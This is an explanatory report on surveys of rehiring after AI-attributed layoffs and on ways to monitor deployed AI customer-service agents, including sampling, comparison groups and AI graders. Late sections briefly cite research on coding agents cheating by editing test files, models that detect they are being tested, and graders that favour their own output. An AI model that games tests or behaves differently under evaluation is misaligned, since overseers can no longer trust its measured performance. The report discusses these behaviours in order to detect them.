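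In early 2025, Orgvue surveyed 1,163 senior leaders, most of them at large organisations, and 39% said they had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI. Of those, 55% (about 21% of all the leaders) admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies (Orgvue, *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant*, 2025). A leader who thought the company had dismissed the wrong people could give this answer without regretting the cuts as a whole, but Canadian HR Reporter reported that 55% "said it was the wrong decision". According to *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026), the research company Forrester says that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. This may be a stronger restatement of Orgvue's result.

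In September 2025 Orgvue surveyed 300 US human resources managers. Of the organisations that had made redundancies because AI promised savings, 32% had to rehire (*New research exposes the complexity of deploying AI systems in the workforce*, 2026). Orgvue did not publish how many of the 300 managers worked at such organisations. If it was 100, the sampling error would be about nine percentage points either way, so the exact match with Robert Half's 32% is partly luck.

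*AI-led layoffs* (Careerminds, 2026) reports a much higher figure, based on a survey of 600 human resources professionals who had all made layoffs in the previous 12 months. Among companies that had made layoffs because of AI, 32.7% had refilled between a quarter and half of the roles, and 35.6% had refilled more than half. The combined 68% is twice Robert Half's rate, although both surveys describe employers that had cut jobs after adopting AI. The gap may arise because human resources staff see hiring across a whole organisation, while a hiring manager may know only one team. Careerminds may also have asked only people whose companies had rehired how many roles they refilled, in which case the two figures can't be compared.

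Careerminds' data doesn't support some of its other claims. It states in a heading that 75% of organisations found the redundancies "cost more than they saved", but only 30.9% reported this, and another 42.4% broke even. It also presents rehiring as fast because only 2.1% of companies waited over a year, but its respondents had made layoffs within the past year, so hardly any could have waited that long.

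### One in five workers

SHL, which sells employee assessments, surveyed workers instead, commissioning an online survey of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain in June and July 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), 19% of the American respondents and 13% of the British said that AI had replaced them and that the same employer had later asked them back. The question was about invitations, so some of these people may never have returned.

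In SmarterArticles' more detailed account, the 19% asked back are a share of all American respondents, including those AI had never replaced. The headline of *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026) changes the denominator, saying that nearly 20% of US workers "replaced by AI" are being asked back.

But 19% can't be right for the whole workforce. Fortune (2026) reported researchers' estimate of about 125 million US jobs, and 19% of that is almost 24 million. When the survey was released, US employers had attributed just over 120,000 job cuts in 2026 to AI, according to *AI rebounding will cost more* (Tilo, 2026). That count includes only announced cuts that employers attributed to AI, so it is too low, but probably not 200 times too low. Some respondents may have interpreted "replaced" loosely, perhaps counting a change of duties. The survey also left out people who had lost a job to AI and were still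 unemployed.

### Employment records

Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs* used employment records for 2.4 million employees at 142 companies rather than a survey. It found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees returned to the same employer, on average in just under six months. The records run from 2018 to 2024, and Visier counted people who returned within 15 months, according to Briefly's *Here are the workers who are most likely to 'boomerang' back*.

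These are layoffs for any reason, and most of them predate the current AI agents, so the 5.3% is closer to a normal rehiring rate than to a measure of AI's failures. According to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025), the rate had been relatively stable since 2018 but had recently risen, and Visier researcher Andrea Derler said it was hard to tell why. TechSpot's retelling changed this to "a recent steady rise".

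| Source | Percentage of whom | What they did or reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half | Managers who cut positions after implementing AI | Added positions back | 32% |
| Orgvue, 2025 | Leaders who made staff redundant because of AI | Admitted wrong decisions | 55% |
| Orgvue, 2026 | Organisations that cut staff for AI savings | Had to rehire | 32% |
| Careerminds | Companies that made AI-led layoffs | Refilled at least a quarter of the roles | 68% |
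| SHL | All employed US respondents | Replaced by AI, then asked back | 19% |
| Visier | Employees laid off for any reason | Returned to the same employer | 5.3% |

Rates of 32% and 5% can both be correct if the first counts employers and the second counts jobs. Suppose that 200 employers cut 20 jobs each because of AI, or 4,000 jobs in total. Later, 64 of those employers (32%) refill five jobs each. Former employees take 200 of the 320 refilled jobs, which is 5% of the 4,000 cut, and newcomers take the rest.

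| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of all employers refilled jobs? | 64 ÷ 1,000 | 6.4% |
| What share of employers that cut jobs refilled some? | 64 ÷ 200 | 32% |
| What share of the jobs came back? | 320 ÷ 4,000 | 8% |
| What share of the dismissed people came back? | 200 ÷ 4,000 | 5% |

In a survey of 750 US chief financial officers, 44% planned some AI-related job cuts in 2026, but the planned cuts came to only 0.4% of jobs, Fortune reported.

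Careerminds' result is harder to reconcile with Visier's. Even if each company refilled the fewest roles its answer allows, the average company would have refilled about 26% of the roles it had cut. That fits Visier's return rate of near 5% only if new hires took most of the refilled jobs, or if companies reverse layoffs attributed to AI far more often than other layoffs.

### Forecasts of rehiring

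News reports often set these surveys beside forecasts from Gartner and Forrester, two companies that advise businesses on technology. In February 2026 Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. In September Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 employers would need to rehire 30% of the employees they had replaced with AI. The first forecast is about the share of companies and the second is about the share of employees, so the lower number doesn't mean Gartner lowered its forecast. The second is harder to test, because an employer may need to rehire someone but not do it.

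Forrester predicted in late 2025 that employers would quietly reverse half of the layoffs they attributed to AI, hiring offshore or at lower pay. According to the headline of Stan's article, this is already happening. Gartner, by contrast, expects rehiring to cost more. In Visier's records, returning employees received a 5% pay rise, while colleagues who had stayed received 2%. Forrester and Gartner could both be right about cost if former employees return on better terms while cheaper workers abroad fill other jobs.

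Even if many of the companies that cut staff later rehire, they may be a small share of all companies. When Gartner surveyed 321 customer service leaders in October 2025, only 20% had reduced staff because of AI, according to TechSpot. If half of those rehired, that would be one customer service organisation in ten. Fortune (2026) reported a much higher figure from a different Gartner study, in which 80% of the companies surveyed had reduced their workforce, and the reductions had no correlation with higher returns. Estimates of how many employers have cut staff therefore depend heavily on which companies Gartner surveys and what it asks them.

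As of December 2026, the evidence doesn't settle whether the forecasts are right. Robert Half and Orgvue both found 32%, well short of Gartner's 50%, while Careerminds' 68% already exceeds it. If "by 2027" means before 2027 begins, Gartner's forecast has less than a month left, but Gartner may mean the end of 2027. The forecasts about people and layoffs are even harder to check, because Visier's records stop in 2024 and don't show whether a new hire filled a job that someone else had lost.

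Rehiring has not stopped job cuts attributed to AI. Employers cited AI more often than any other reason for US job cuts in 2026, and it accounted for about 21% of the total, according to Tilo. Employers' stated reasons may exaggerate its role. Orgvue's *Fortune 500 companies struggling to deliver tangible benefits from AI* (2026), an analysis of annual reports, attributes less than 10% of restructurings partly to AI. This figure is not directly comparable with the 21%, because one restructuring can remove thousands of jobs. *Fired by AI Rehired by Reality* (2026) argues that early adopters overestimated how many whole jobs, as opposed to tasks, they could automate, but that automation as a whole is not reversing. The continuing cuts fit that view better than they fit a general retreat from AI.

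### The story about IBM

IBM often appears in lists of companies that replaced people with AI and hired them back. In the usual version of the story, its human resources agent, AskHR, handled 94% of requests, and IBM had to bring people back for the other 6%.

There is little evidence of rehiring. The Washington Times (2026) listed IBM among companies that had added "undisclosed numbers of workers in redefined roles" to help steer their AI services, but this doesn't show that former employees returned or that the new jobs were in human resources. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said in 2025 that AI had taken over the work of a few hundred human resources staff, and that IBM's total employment had grown because it hired more programmers and salespeople. IBM does not appear to have said that it gave the human resources work back to people.

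If "handled" means that no employee had to take over, the 94% is only a containment rate. It also doesn't mean that the agent did 94% of the department's work. Suppose the agent handled 940 of 1,000 requests that would each take a person three minutes, and the other 60 would each take an hour. The agent would save 47 hours of work and leave employees 60 hours, more than half of the original workload.

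IBM's plans for more entry-level hiring would count as a reversal only if the recruits took over work that the company had given to AI. New programmers or salespeople wouldn't count, even if IBM hired them with money it had saved in human resources. IBISWorld's *The Doorman Fallacy* treats IBM as a partial success for automation, which fits the evidence better than the popular story of a full reversal.

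### Failures that never become reversals

An organisation has to notice a failure before it can reverse a deployment because of it, and outsiders learn the reason only if someone discloses it. For failures that lead to a public reversal:

known cases = deployments × share that fail × share of failures noticed × share of those reversed and disclosed

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 deployments fail, organisations notice half of the failures, and half of those lead to a public reversal. That gives 25 known cases. If 500 deployments fail but organisations notice only a tenth of the failures, the same rate of public reversal also gives 25. The number of known reversals therefore can't show whether 10% or 50% of deployments fail. Better monitoring would also increase the number of known cases without any system getting worse.

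Surveys reveal some mistakes that companies wouldn't disclose publicly, because managers can admit to them without their company being named. But surveys miss mistakes that managers haven't noticed. A manager who trusts a misleading satisfaction score will report no regret, and an employer that never refilled its jobs may have replaced people successfully or may not know that service has got worse.

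Some of the known reversals happened for reasons other than AI failure. The Commonwealth Bank misjudged its call volumes, and some of Robert Half's Canadian managers restored positions because business had grown. Such cases raise the count of reversals and undetected failures lower it, both by unknown amounts.

### Replacements that worked

Some employers report that their cuts worked. Among Careerminds' respondents, 21.4% said AI had fully replaced the roles without operational problems, and another 66.1% said it had successfully replaced some of them. About 27% said they had come out ahead after the cost of rehiring. These answers are evidence against the idea that nearly every replacement fails, but like the reports of regret, they rely on the same respondents' impressions.

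Stronger evidence comes from a field experiment on job interviews that the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel published in 2025. They worked with a recruitment firm and randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, human recruiters assessed the interviews and decided whom to hire. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days.

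Random assignment gave the AI and the recruiters applicants of about the same quality. The researchers also followed people into the job, where the effects of a polite but useless interview would have had time to show. But 30 days is a short follow-up, and the experiment covered only one firm. The AI replaced recruiters only in the interview, and the firm still needed them to assess the answers.

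## Checking results with samples, comparison groups and follow-up

The job-interview experiment could isolate the AI's effect because the AI interviewed a randomly chosen set of applicants. A company can test its own AI agent the same way, but having people read a random sample of finished cases is a cheaper way to start.

### Reading finished cases at random

Reviewing only complaints and escalations misses failures that produce neither. Suppose an AI agent receives 10,000 contacts in a week, passes 3,000 to people and marks 7,000 as solved. Of those 7,000 customers, 700 still have their problem, but only 35 of them complain. A team that reads every complaint and escalation will read 3,035 cases and find 35 of the 700 failures. If the team checked a random sample of 300 of the 7,000, it would find about 30 failures and could estimate that between 7% and 14% of the contacts marked as solved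 had failed.

A trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba suggests how much companies can miss if they review only escalated chats. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied customer service workers who supervised an AI agent on Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site. The agent finished 35% of its chats without a person stepping in. Customers rated those chats 0.86 points lower, on a five-point scale, than similar chats that people handled alone. That gap was almost as large as the 0.93 points for chats that software passed to a person because the customer seemed frustrated. But these customers were about as likely as others to come back with the same problem when the agent had finished their chats alone, so they may have disliked the agent's manner more than its answers.

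Software should choose the sample, because a supervisor might avoid long or awkward cases. The sample should include cases the system marks as solved and cases customers abandoned. Reviewers need to see the customer's account as well as the conversation, so they can check, for example, whether the agent really cancelled an order. They should not see how the system labelled the case, since the label could influence them.

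### When the sample contains no failures

Suppose reviewers read 300 random cases and find nothing wrong. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, each case would have a 99% chance of being fine, and the chance that all 300 were fine would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

At a higher failure rate, a clean sample of 300 would be even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper limit. There is a simple shortcut for calculating it:

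95% upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases reviewed

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude from a record without complications that an operation has no risk. The rule works for samples of more than 30.

| Random cases reviewed, no failures found | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100,000 contacts |
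|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

The limit depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of contacts. It holds only if reviewers recognise every failure. If they recognise only half, 300 clean cases rule out a failure rate above 2%, not 1%. Random review is a poor way to find rare but serious failures, because ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean cases.

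### Detecting a fall in quality

Detecting a change takes more cases than finding a common failure. Suppose people resolve 85% of a certain kind of request, and a company wants to know whether its AI agent resolves only 80%. Two random samples will differ a little by chance even if the true rates are equal, so the company has to decide how large a difference should trigger an alarm.

By convention, it might accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when the rates are the same (the "5% level") and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of five points ("80% power"). These two choices give the multiplier 7.84 in the formula:

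cases in each group ≈ 7.84 × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.20) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900

With 900 cases in each group, the measured gap between the two rates typically differs from the true gap by about 1.8 points. The company raises an alarm if the measured gap exceeds 3.5 points, about twice that typical error. If the true gap is five points, the company will raise the alarm about four times in five.

Detecting a smaller drop requires a much larger sample, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. A drop from 85% to 82.5% requires about 3,400 cases in each group. A company that wants a separate answer for each of five kinds of request needs five samples of this size.

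A company can save work by using an outcome that computers record for every case, such as whether the customer came back within a week. The AI's rate is then known almost exactly, so the uncertainty comes from the sample of cases handled by people. With the same rates of 85% and 80%, the company would need only about 400 of those cases.

### Keeping a human comparison group

A company can keep a human comparison group, which is a randomly chosen share of cases that it still gives to people, and compare their results with the AI's over the same weeks. This avoids a problem with using people's results from the year before, which is that the products, customers and questions may have changed since then.

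The company needs to sort each request by kind before randomly assigning it to the AI or a person. It then compares results within each kind, because a system that gets easier requests can look better while performing worse. Each request stays in its original group, so if the AI passes one to a person or the customer gives up, the outcome still counts in the AI's results.

In the Alibaba trial, 647 workers were randomly assigned to supervise the AI agent or work without it for 17 days in August 2024. Alibaba labelled every chat in both groups as suitable or unsuitable for the AI, so Wang and colleagues could compare the same type of chat across groups. The table shows the difference between the two groups.

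| | All chats | Suitable for AI | Unsuitable for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | 3.2% shorter | 16.8% shorter | 1.8% shorter |
| Customer rating, out of 5 | No clear change | 0.41 lower | 0.09 higher |
| Repeat contact within 7 days | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Only 5.8% of the chats were suitable for the AI, so a 0.41-point drop in their ratings lowered the overall average by about 0.02. The overall figures would therefore have looked like a success, with faster service and no loss of quality. The higher ratings for the other chats were a real benefit, apparently because workers could give them more attention. Customers rated only 17% of chats, though the response rate was similar in both groups.

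A Chinese consumer lender permanently kept a comparison group. Each month it took a random 10% of newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42). AI made the calls for half of these through the fifth day after the missed payment, and people took over on the sixth. People made every call for the other half. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that by day 5 the AI group had repaid less than the other group, with a gap equal to 12% of the overdue amount. The gap shrank to 2% by day 10 and 0.8% by day 30, but barely narrowed further over the rest of the year. Borrowers the AI had called were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of their next 12 payments.

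These AI callers date from about 2021, so the results are a poor guide to current systems, but the design is still useful. In one upgrade, the AI callers collected three percentage points more over the first five days. Human callers then collected three points less on day six, because the AI had left them harder cases, and total repayments hardly changed. A lender that looked only at the AI's results would have overestimated the upgrade's benefit.

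Randomly assigned groups may also stop being comparable if the analysis drops some of the cases. Javo tested its AI sales agent against human chat staff on 20 websites between May and September 2026, randomly assigning each visitor to one group for the whole trial. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that 11.26% of visitors who chatted with the agent went on to buy, book or make a serious enquiry, against 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. The agent cost 1.8% as much per conversation. But these figures leave out visitors who didn't chat. Visitors chose whether to chat, and the AI's chat window could greet them first, so the people who chatted with the agent may have differed from those who chatted with staff. Comparing all visitors in each group would avoid this problem. Javo also had an interest in the result because it sells the agent.

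A company loses this kind of evidence once it dismisses its last human team. Suppose repeat contacts rise from 20% to 26% after the company launches a complicated new product. If they also rose to 25% among customers served by people, the AI accounts for only one point of the increase. Without the human group, the company can't tell whether the agent got worse or the questions got harder. Alibaba gave the AI agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended, so this trial could not measure later effects. It had done the same with an AI assistant for service staff six months earlier, according to *Generative AI in Action* (2026).

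### Following cases after they close

A reviewer who reads a conversation on the day it ends can't know whether a promised refund arrived. The company has to check later and look beyond the channel where the conversation took place.

| What to follow | How to check it | A failure this can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat contacts | Link chats, calls and emails by customer and subject | The customer gives up on the chat and phones the next day |
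| Refunds and other promised actions | Compare the agent's messages with payment and order records | The agent promises a refund that nobody issues |
| Complaints | Trace each complaint back to the first contact | The customer complains to a regulator about a case marked as solved |
| Abandoned requests | Contact a random sample of people who left | The customer leaves because the agent keeps asking the same question |

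The waiting period should suit the request, so a promised refund needs longer than a forgotten password. It should be the same for all requests of one kind. If the company counts last week's cases alongside last month's, recent results will look better because fewer of those customers have had time to return.

Repeat contacts are hard to interpret without a comparison. On Taobao, 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same problem within seven days, and people handled most of those chats from start to finish. An AI agent with a 40% repeat-contact rate might seem poor on its own, but it would be slightly better than that average if its cases were equally hard.

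### Planted test cases

A company can also test its agent with requests whose right answers it already knows. AARP's calls to the Social Security line and the tax auditors' 53 keywords were small tests of this kind. These requests can cover situations that rarely appear in a random sample, such as a customer who reports a death or disputes a large payment. Knowing the right answer in advance also leaves reviewers less room to disagree.

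One attempt at each case is not enough, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. If an agent fails a case one time in ten, a single attempt has a 10% chance of revealing the problem, while ten attempts have a 65% chance of revealing it at least once. Giving the same cases to human staff would show whether they do better than the agent.

Planted cases test only for problems that someone has thought of, and Ford's design requirements had the same weakness. Developers may also adjust an agent until it passes a familiar set of cases without improving the rest of its work. Some models can detect that they are being tested, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST. The company should therefore make the cases look like ordinary requests and replace them regularly.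 It also has to exclude them from its normal statistics.

### Cutting staff in stages

The results matter most when a company decides how many people it still needs. Suppose 100 people handle its customer requests. The company could give the AI a fifth of the suitable requests without cutting any jobs, then wait until enough of the cases handled by the AI and by staff have passed the follow-up period. If the AI's results compare well with the staff's and the staff's workload has fallen, the company could leave the next ten vacancies unfilled and repeat the test with a larger share. Workload has to be checked separately, as the Commonwealth Bank found.

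The company should write down its conditions for reversal before cutting any staff. For example, it might return work to people if the AI's resolution rate falls more than 3.5 percentage points below the human group's, or if overtime rises for two months in a row. The managers who approved the cuts have a reason to explain away bad results, and written conditions make that harder.

Staff also need a way to report problems to someone whose targets don't depend on the savings, such as an internal auditor. At Presto and the Commonwealth Bank, internal warnings changed little until a regulator or a tribunal became involved. An auditor who receives a report can check a random sample of similar cases to see whether the problem is common.

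A comparison group is usually too small to take all the work back. Suppose the AI does the work of 60 people and 40 remain. If the company has to return half of the AI's work to people at once, it needs the equivalent of 30 more staff. If the remaining 40 work 15% overtime, they cover six of those, leaving a shortage of 24. The company could fill the gap with former service staff who now do other jobs, or return the work more slowly while it trains new people. The Social Security Administration could move field office employees to its phone line because it still employed them.

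Workers who stay also need practice handling cases. Wang and colleagues warn that workers who only supervise an AI may lose the knowledge of customers' problems that they would keep by also handling their own cases. They did not measure this loss, and they note that specialist supervisors might step in sooner when a chat goes wrong.

### How organisations check agents now

Few published accounts describe all of these checks. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 AI agents that were in use or in a pilot (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Only 39% compared their agent with the software or people that had done the work before, and 26% said no meaningful comparison existed. The results may not be typical, since many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks.

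Human checking was more common. Of the 31 respondents who described their methods, 74% relied on people to judge whether the agent's output was correct. In many of these systems, an expert approves the output before anyone uses it. This protects quality, but a company that deploys an agent to save the expert's time will want to remove the check. Some teams already have an automated grader send doubtful cases to experts, and also review a random sample of the cases the grader was confident about.

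Research on AI agents has a similar gap. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (2025) reviewed published evaluations and found that 83% used technical measures, 30% measured how well the system served people, and only 15% did both.

NIST held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts as well as staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants reported a lack of agreed methods, baseline measurements and thresholds for taking action. Rao and colleagues report that the true outcome of a case often arrives late, is expensive to establish or never becomes available. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues had this problem with an AI agent used in insurance. Its mistakes became apparent only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

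### Cost, privacy, consent and delay

These checks cost money, but often little compared with the savings. At ten minutes a case, reviewing 300 cases takes 50 hours. Using 5% of contacts as a comparison group gives up about 5% of the labour saving. At a company with 10,000 suitable contacts a week, that group would reach 900 cases in less than two weeks. A company with 1,000 a week would need 18 weeks, so it might do better to use a larger group or accept that it can detect only large falls. A business with 50 contacts a week can read them all.

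Privacy is a harder objection, because reviewers may see medical or financial details. Removing names from transcripts helps, but a reviewer needs to know who the customer is to check whether a refund arrived. Software can instead match the case to the payment record and show the reviewer only the result. A random sample also exposes far fewer customers than reviewing every conversation.

Customers may object to being randomly assigned to an AI or a person. The website owners in Tannenbaum gave written consent, and the chat window told visitors that the assistant was an AI, but a website owner can't consent on a visitor's behalf. A company can reduce the problem by letting customers in either group ask for a human and by excluding urgent or dangerous cases from random assignment. Sending every customer to the AI also happens without their consent, and it leaves the company with no comparison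 group.

The strongest objection is that some results arrive too late to guide a decision. For example, a comparison group doesn't shorten the wait to see how long a car part lasts. In customer service, a company can use quick measures to stop a bad rollout and slower ones to decide on permanent cuts. At the Chinese lender, the AI's poor performance was clear within five days, but its effect on later payments took months to measure. Repeated checks also raise the risk of a false alarm. If a company tests its accumulating data five times at the 5% level, the overall risk is about 14%, so it needs a stricter threshold for each test.

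### Monitoring duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to monitor their systems. It places duties on "deployers", meaning organisations that use an AI system in their work, if the law classifies the system as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, these deployers must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
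- monitor the system according to the provider's instructions;
- suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk;
- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before using it on them in the workplace.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by August 2030 even for unchanged systems.

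Many customer service bots will never fall under these duties. Annex III covers areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and customer service is not on the list. A bot can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product. But software has no safety function under the amendment if it is meant only for user assistance, service efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety.

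The classification depends on what the system does, so a bot that assesses a customer's credit could be high-risk even if it works through a support chat. Klarna's assistant would probably fall outside the rules if it only explains credit decisions that another system has made. The Commission published draft guidelines on such questions in May 2026, but even the final version won't be binding, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte.

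Since August 2026, a separate rule has required that users of ordinary support bots know they are talking to a chatbot. Even for high-risk systems, Article 26 doesn't require random samples, a human comparison group or a count of solved problems. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules that already apply to them. A deployer that deletes its logs after the six-month minimum can't use them to trace effects that last a year, like those at the Chinese lender.

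## Using software to check AI agents

Reading every conversation would use up much of the labour an AI agent saves. Reviewing 10,000 conversations a week at ten minutes each would take about 42 full-time reviewers. People can therefore read only a small share, and some companies check the rest with an automated grader, an AI model that checks whether another AI system handled a case well.

Researchers who test AI models face the same costs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a digital-work benchmark that became expensive to score by hand. The organisation built a grader that opens each piece of work in the real application and assesses whether a client would accept it, but concluded that human judges were still necessary.

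### From conversation to score

To check how an AI agent handled a customer's request for a refund on a broken kettle, software first collects the record of the case, which should include the messages, a log of the agent's actions and the refund policy in force that day. A grader given only the messages would have to rely on the agent's own account of its actions. In one example from the Center for AI Safety, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A grader that saw only the picture might have passed the work.

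The grader then answers written questions about the case, such as whether the agent found the right order, whether the policy entitled the customer to a refund, and whether the log shows a refund of the right amount. Yes-or-no questions work better than a mark out of ten because the company can easily compare the grader's answers with a person's.

The case passes if every answer is yes and fails if any answer is no. If the grader can't answer a question, or gives different answers when run twice, a person reviews the case. People also need to read a random sample of the remaining cases, since the grader can be consistently wrong.

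### Correcting the reported rate

Suppose the agent solves 75% of its cases. The grader passes 95% of the solved cases (the true pass rate) and 40% of the unsolved ones (the false pass rate).

| | Solved | Unsolved | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 7,500 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Grader passes | 7,125 | 1,000 | 8,125 |
| Grader fails | 375 | 1,500 | 1,875 |

The grader reports that the agent solved about 81% of cases, six points too many. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction, which in these terms is:

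true rate = (reported rate − false pass rate) ÷ (true pass rate − false pass rate)

(81.25% − 40%) ÷ (95% − 40%) = 75%

The formula works because this grader would report 40% if the agent solved nothing and 95% if it solved everything. The reported 81.25% is three-quarters of the way from 40 to 95. This narrower range also makes declines look smaller. If the agent's true rate fell by ten percentage points, the reported rate would fall by only 5.5.

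These errors can cost a client money when the vendor bills according to a model's judgments, as Zendesk does by charging for resolutions that a model has confirmed. If that model made errors at the rates in this example, a client paying the list price of $1.50 per resolution would spend $1,500 on the 1,000 unsolved cases that the model passed and save only about $560 on the solved cases that it failed.

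The two error rates have to be estimated from cases that people have read. If reviewers read 400 random cases, about 100 will be unsolved, which is enough to place the false pass rate between 30% and 50%. The corrected result is then accurate to within about 5.5 percentage points. Counting the solved cases among the same 400 would be accurate to within about four points, so for a single week the correction is less accurate than that count. The correction becomes useful when the company can apply the same error rates to many later weeks without reading another 400 cases each time.

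A better way to use the grader in the first week is the method described in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). It starts from the reviewers' result and adjusts it slightly if the grader passes a larger or smaller share of cases in the sample than it does overall, since such a difference suggests that the sample was unusually easy or hard. With the error rates in this example, the adjustment would make 400 human-read cases about as informative as 600 without it.

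*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also warns that the correction becomes unstable when a grader passes solved and unsolved cases at similar rates. If a grader passed 95% of solved cases and 80% of unsolved ones, a one-point error in the reported rate would move the corrected rate by almost seven points.

### When the agent or the work changes

The grader's old error rates may not apply to a new version of the agent. Suppose the company installs a version that solves only 65% of cases, down from 75%, but writes more convincing replies, so the grader now passes 60% of the unsolved cases. The reported rate rises to 83%. Correcting it with the old error rates gives 78%, which looks like a gain of three points even though the true rate has fallen by ten.

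A change in the mix of requests can also change the grader's false pass rate, even if the agent and grader stay the same. For example, the grader might pass 20% of failed password requests and 60% of failed refund disputes. If disputes grow from half of all failures to three-quarters, the false pass rate rises from 40% to 50%. The company should therefore have people read a fresh sample whenever it updates the agent, changes the grader or gives the agent a new kind of request.

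### What a grader can find by reading everything

A grader with these flaws can still find problems that a small human sample would miss. Suppose 200 of the week's 10,000 conversations are about one new product, and the agent fails in 45% of them because its instructions contain an error. A random sample of 300 conversations would include about six on this product, too few for reviewers to notice the problem. The grader reads all 200 and marks about 60 as failures, compared with the 38 or so expected at its usual rate. A gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance. Reviewers could then read those 60 conversations and find the error within a day or two.

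An inaccurate grader can still be used to compare products if it is about equally inaccurate for each one. It applies the same criteria to every case, and the company can rerun it on old conversations after adding a new question.

AI graders can also be accurate on clear-cut questions. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems in a setting where they could easily cheat, for example by editing the test files. The study checked an AI grader against human review and found the grader highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating. Adding hidden tests improved detection very little. However, it is easier to judge whether an agent edited a file than whether it gave a customer good advice.

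### Graders that favour their own work

AI models often rate their own work too highly, which researchers call self-preference. It is hard to measure because a model may score its own answers higher because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's scores for its own answers with "gold judgments", which stand in for the answers' real quality, and counts only the difference as bias.

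Models vary widely in how much they favor their own answers. *UDA* (2025) compared models' ratings of their own answers to the Arena Hard test questions with other models' ratings of the same answers. The self-ratings ranged from 38% lower to 90% higher, so some models are too harsh on themselves. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models, and according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), more capable models were no less biased and sometimes more so.

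Using a different model from the same family may not help either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that grade descriptions of images. In nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen-based models, the grader favoured the other model's descriptions.

Self-preference matters most when a company uses a grader to compare its AI agent with a human comparison group. Suppose the agent and the people each solve 75% of cases, and the grader correctly passes 95% of those. If it also passes 40% of the agent's failures but only 20% of the people's, the agent scores 81% and the people 76%. The company could dismiss staff because of this five-point gap, even though both solved the same share of cases. To avoid this, it has to measure the grader's error rates separately for the agent and the people.

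### Runs that end normally with a wrong result

Graders have particular trouble with silent failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) defines these as runs, or attempts at a task, in which the agent leaves the work incomplete without an error message or unusual delay. Its dataset, SILENT-Bench, builds on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks. Most of its failures are omissions, in which the agent stops before the work is done. To find the step that decided the outcome, the researchers replayed runs with changes instead of asking people to judge.

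An agent that opens the wrong customer's account at the third step can do everything afterwards correctly, so a grader that reads only the closing messages can't find the mistake. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) calls a failed run silent if its last step looks correct. In the paper, AI graders label every step and count a decision as an error only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time.

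Agents often fail to notice when their tools give them wrong information. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), researchers interfered with the software tools that agents were using. The agents treated explicit errors as a problem in 91.3% of 936 trials, but wrong, plausible values in only 58.8% of 374 trials. A support agent that receives the wrong delivery date from an order system may therefore pass it on to the customer in a conversation that looks normal.

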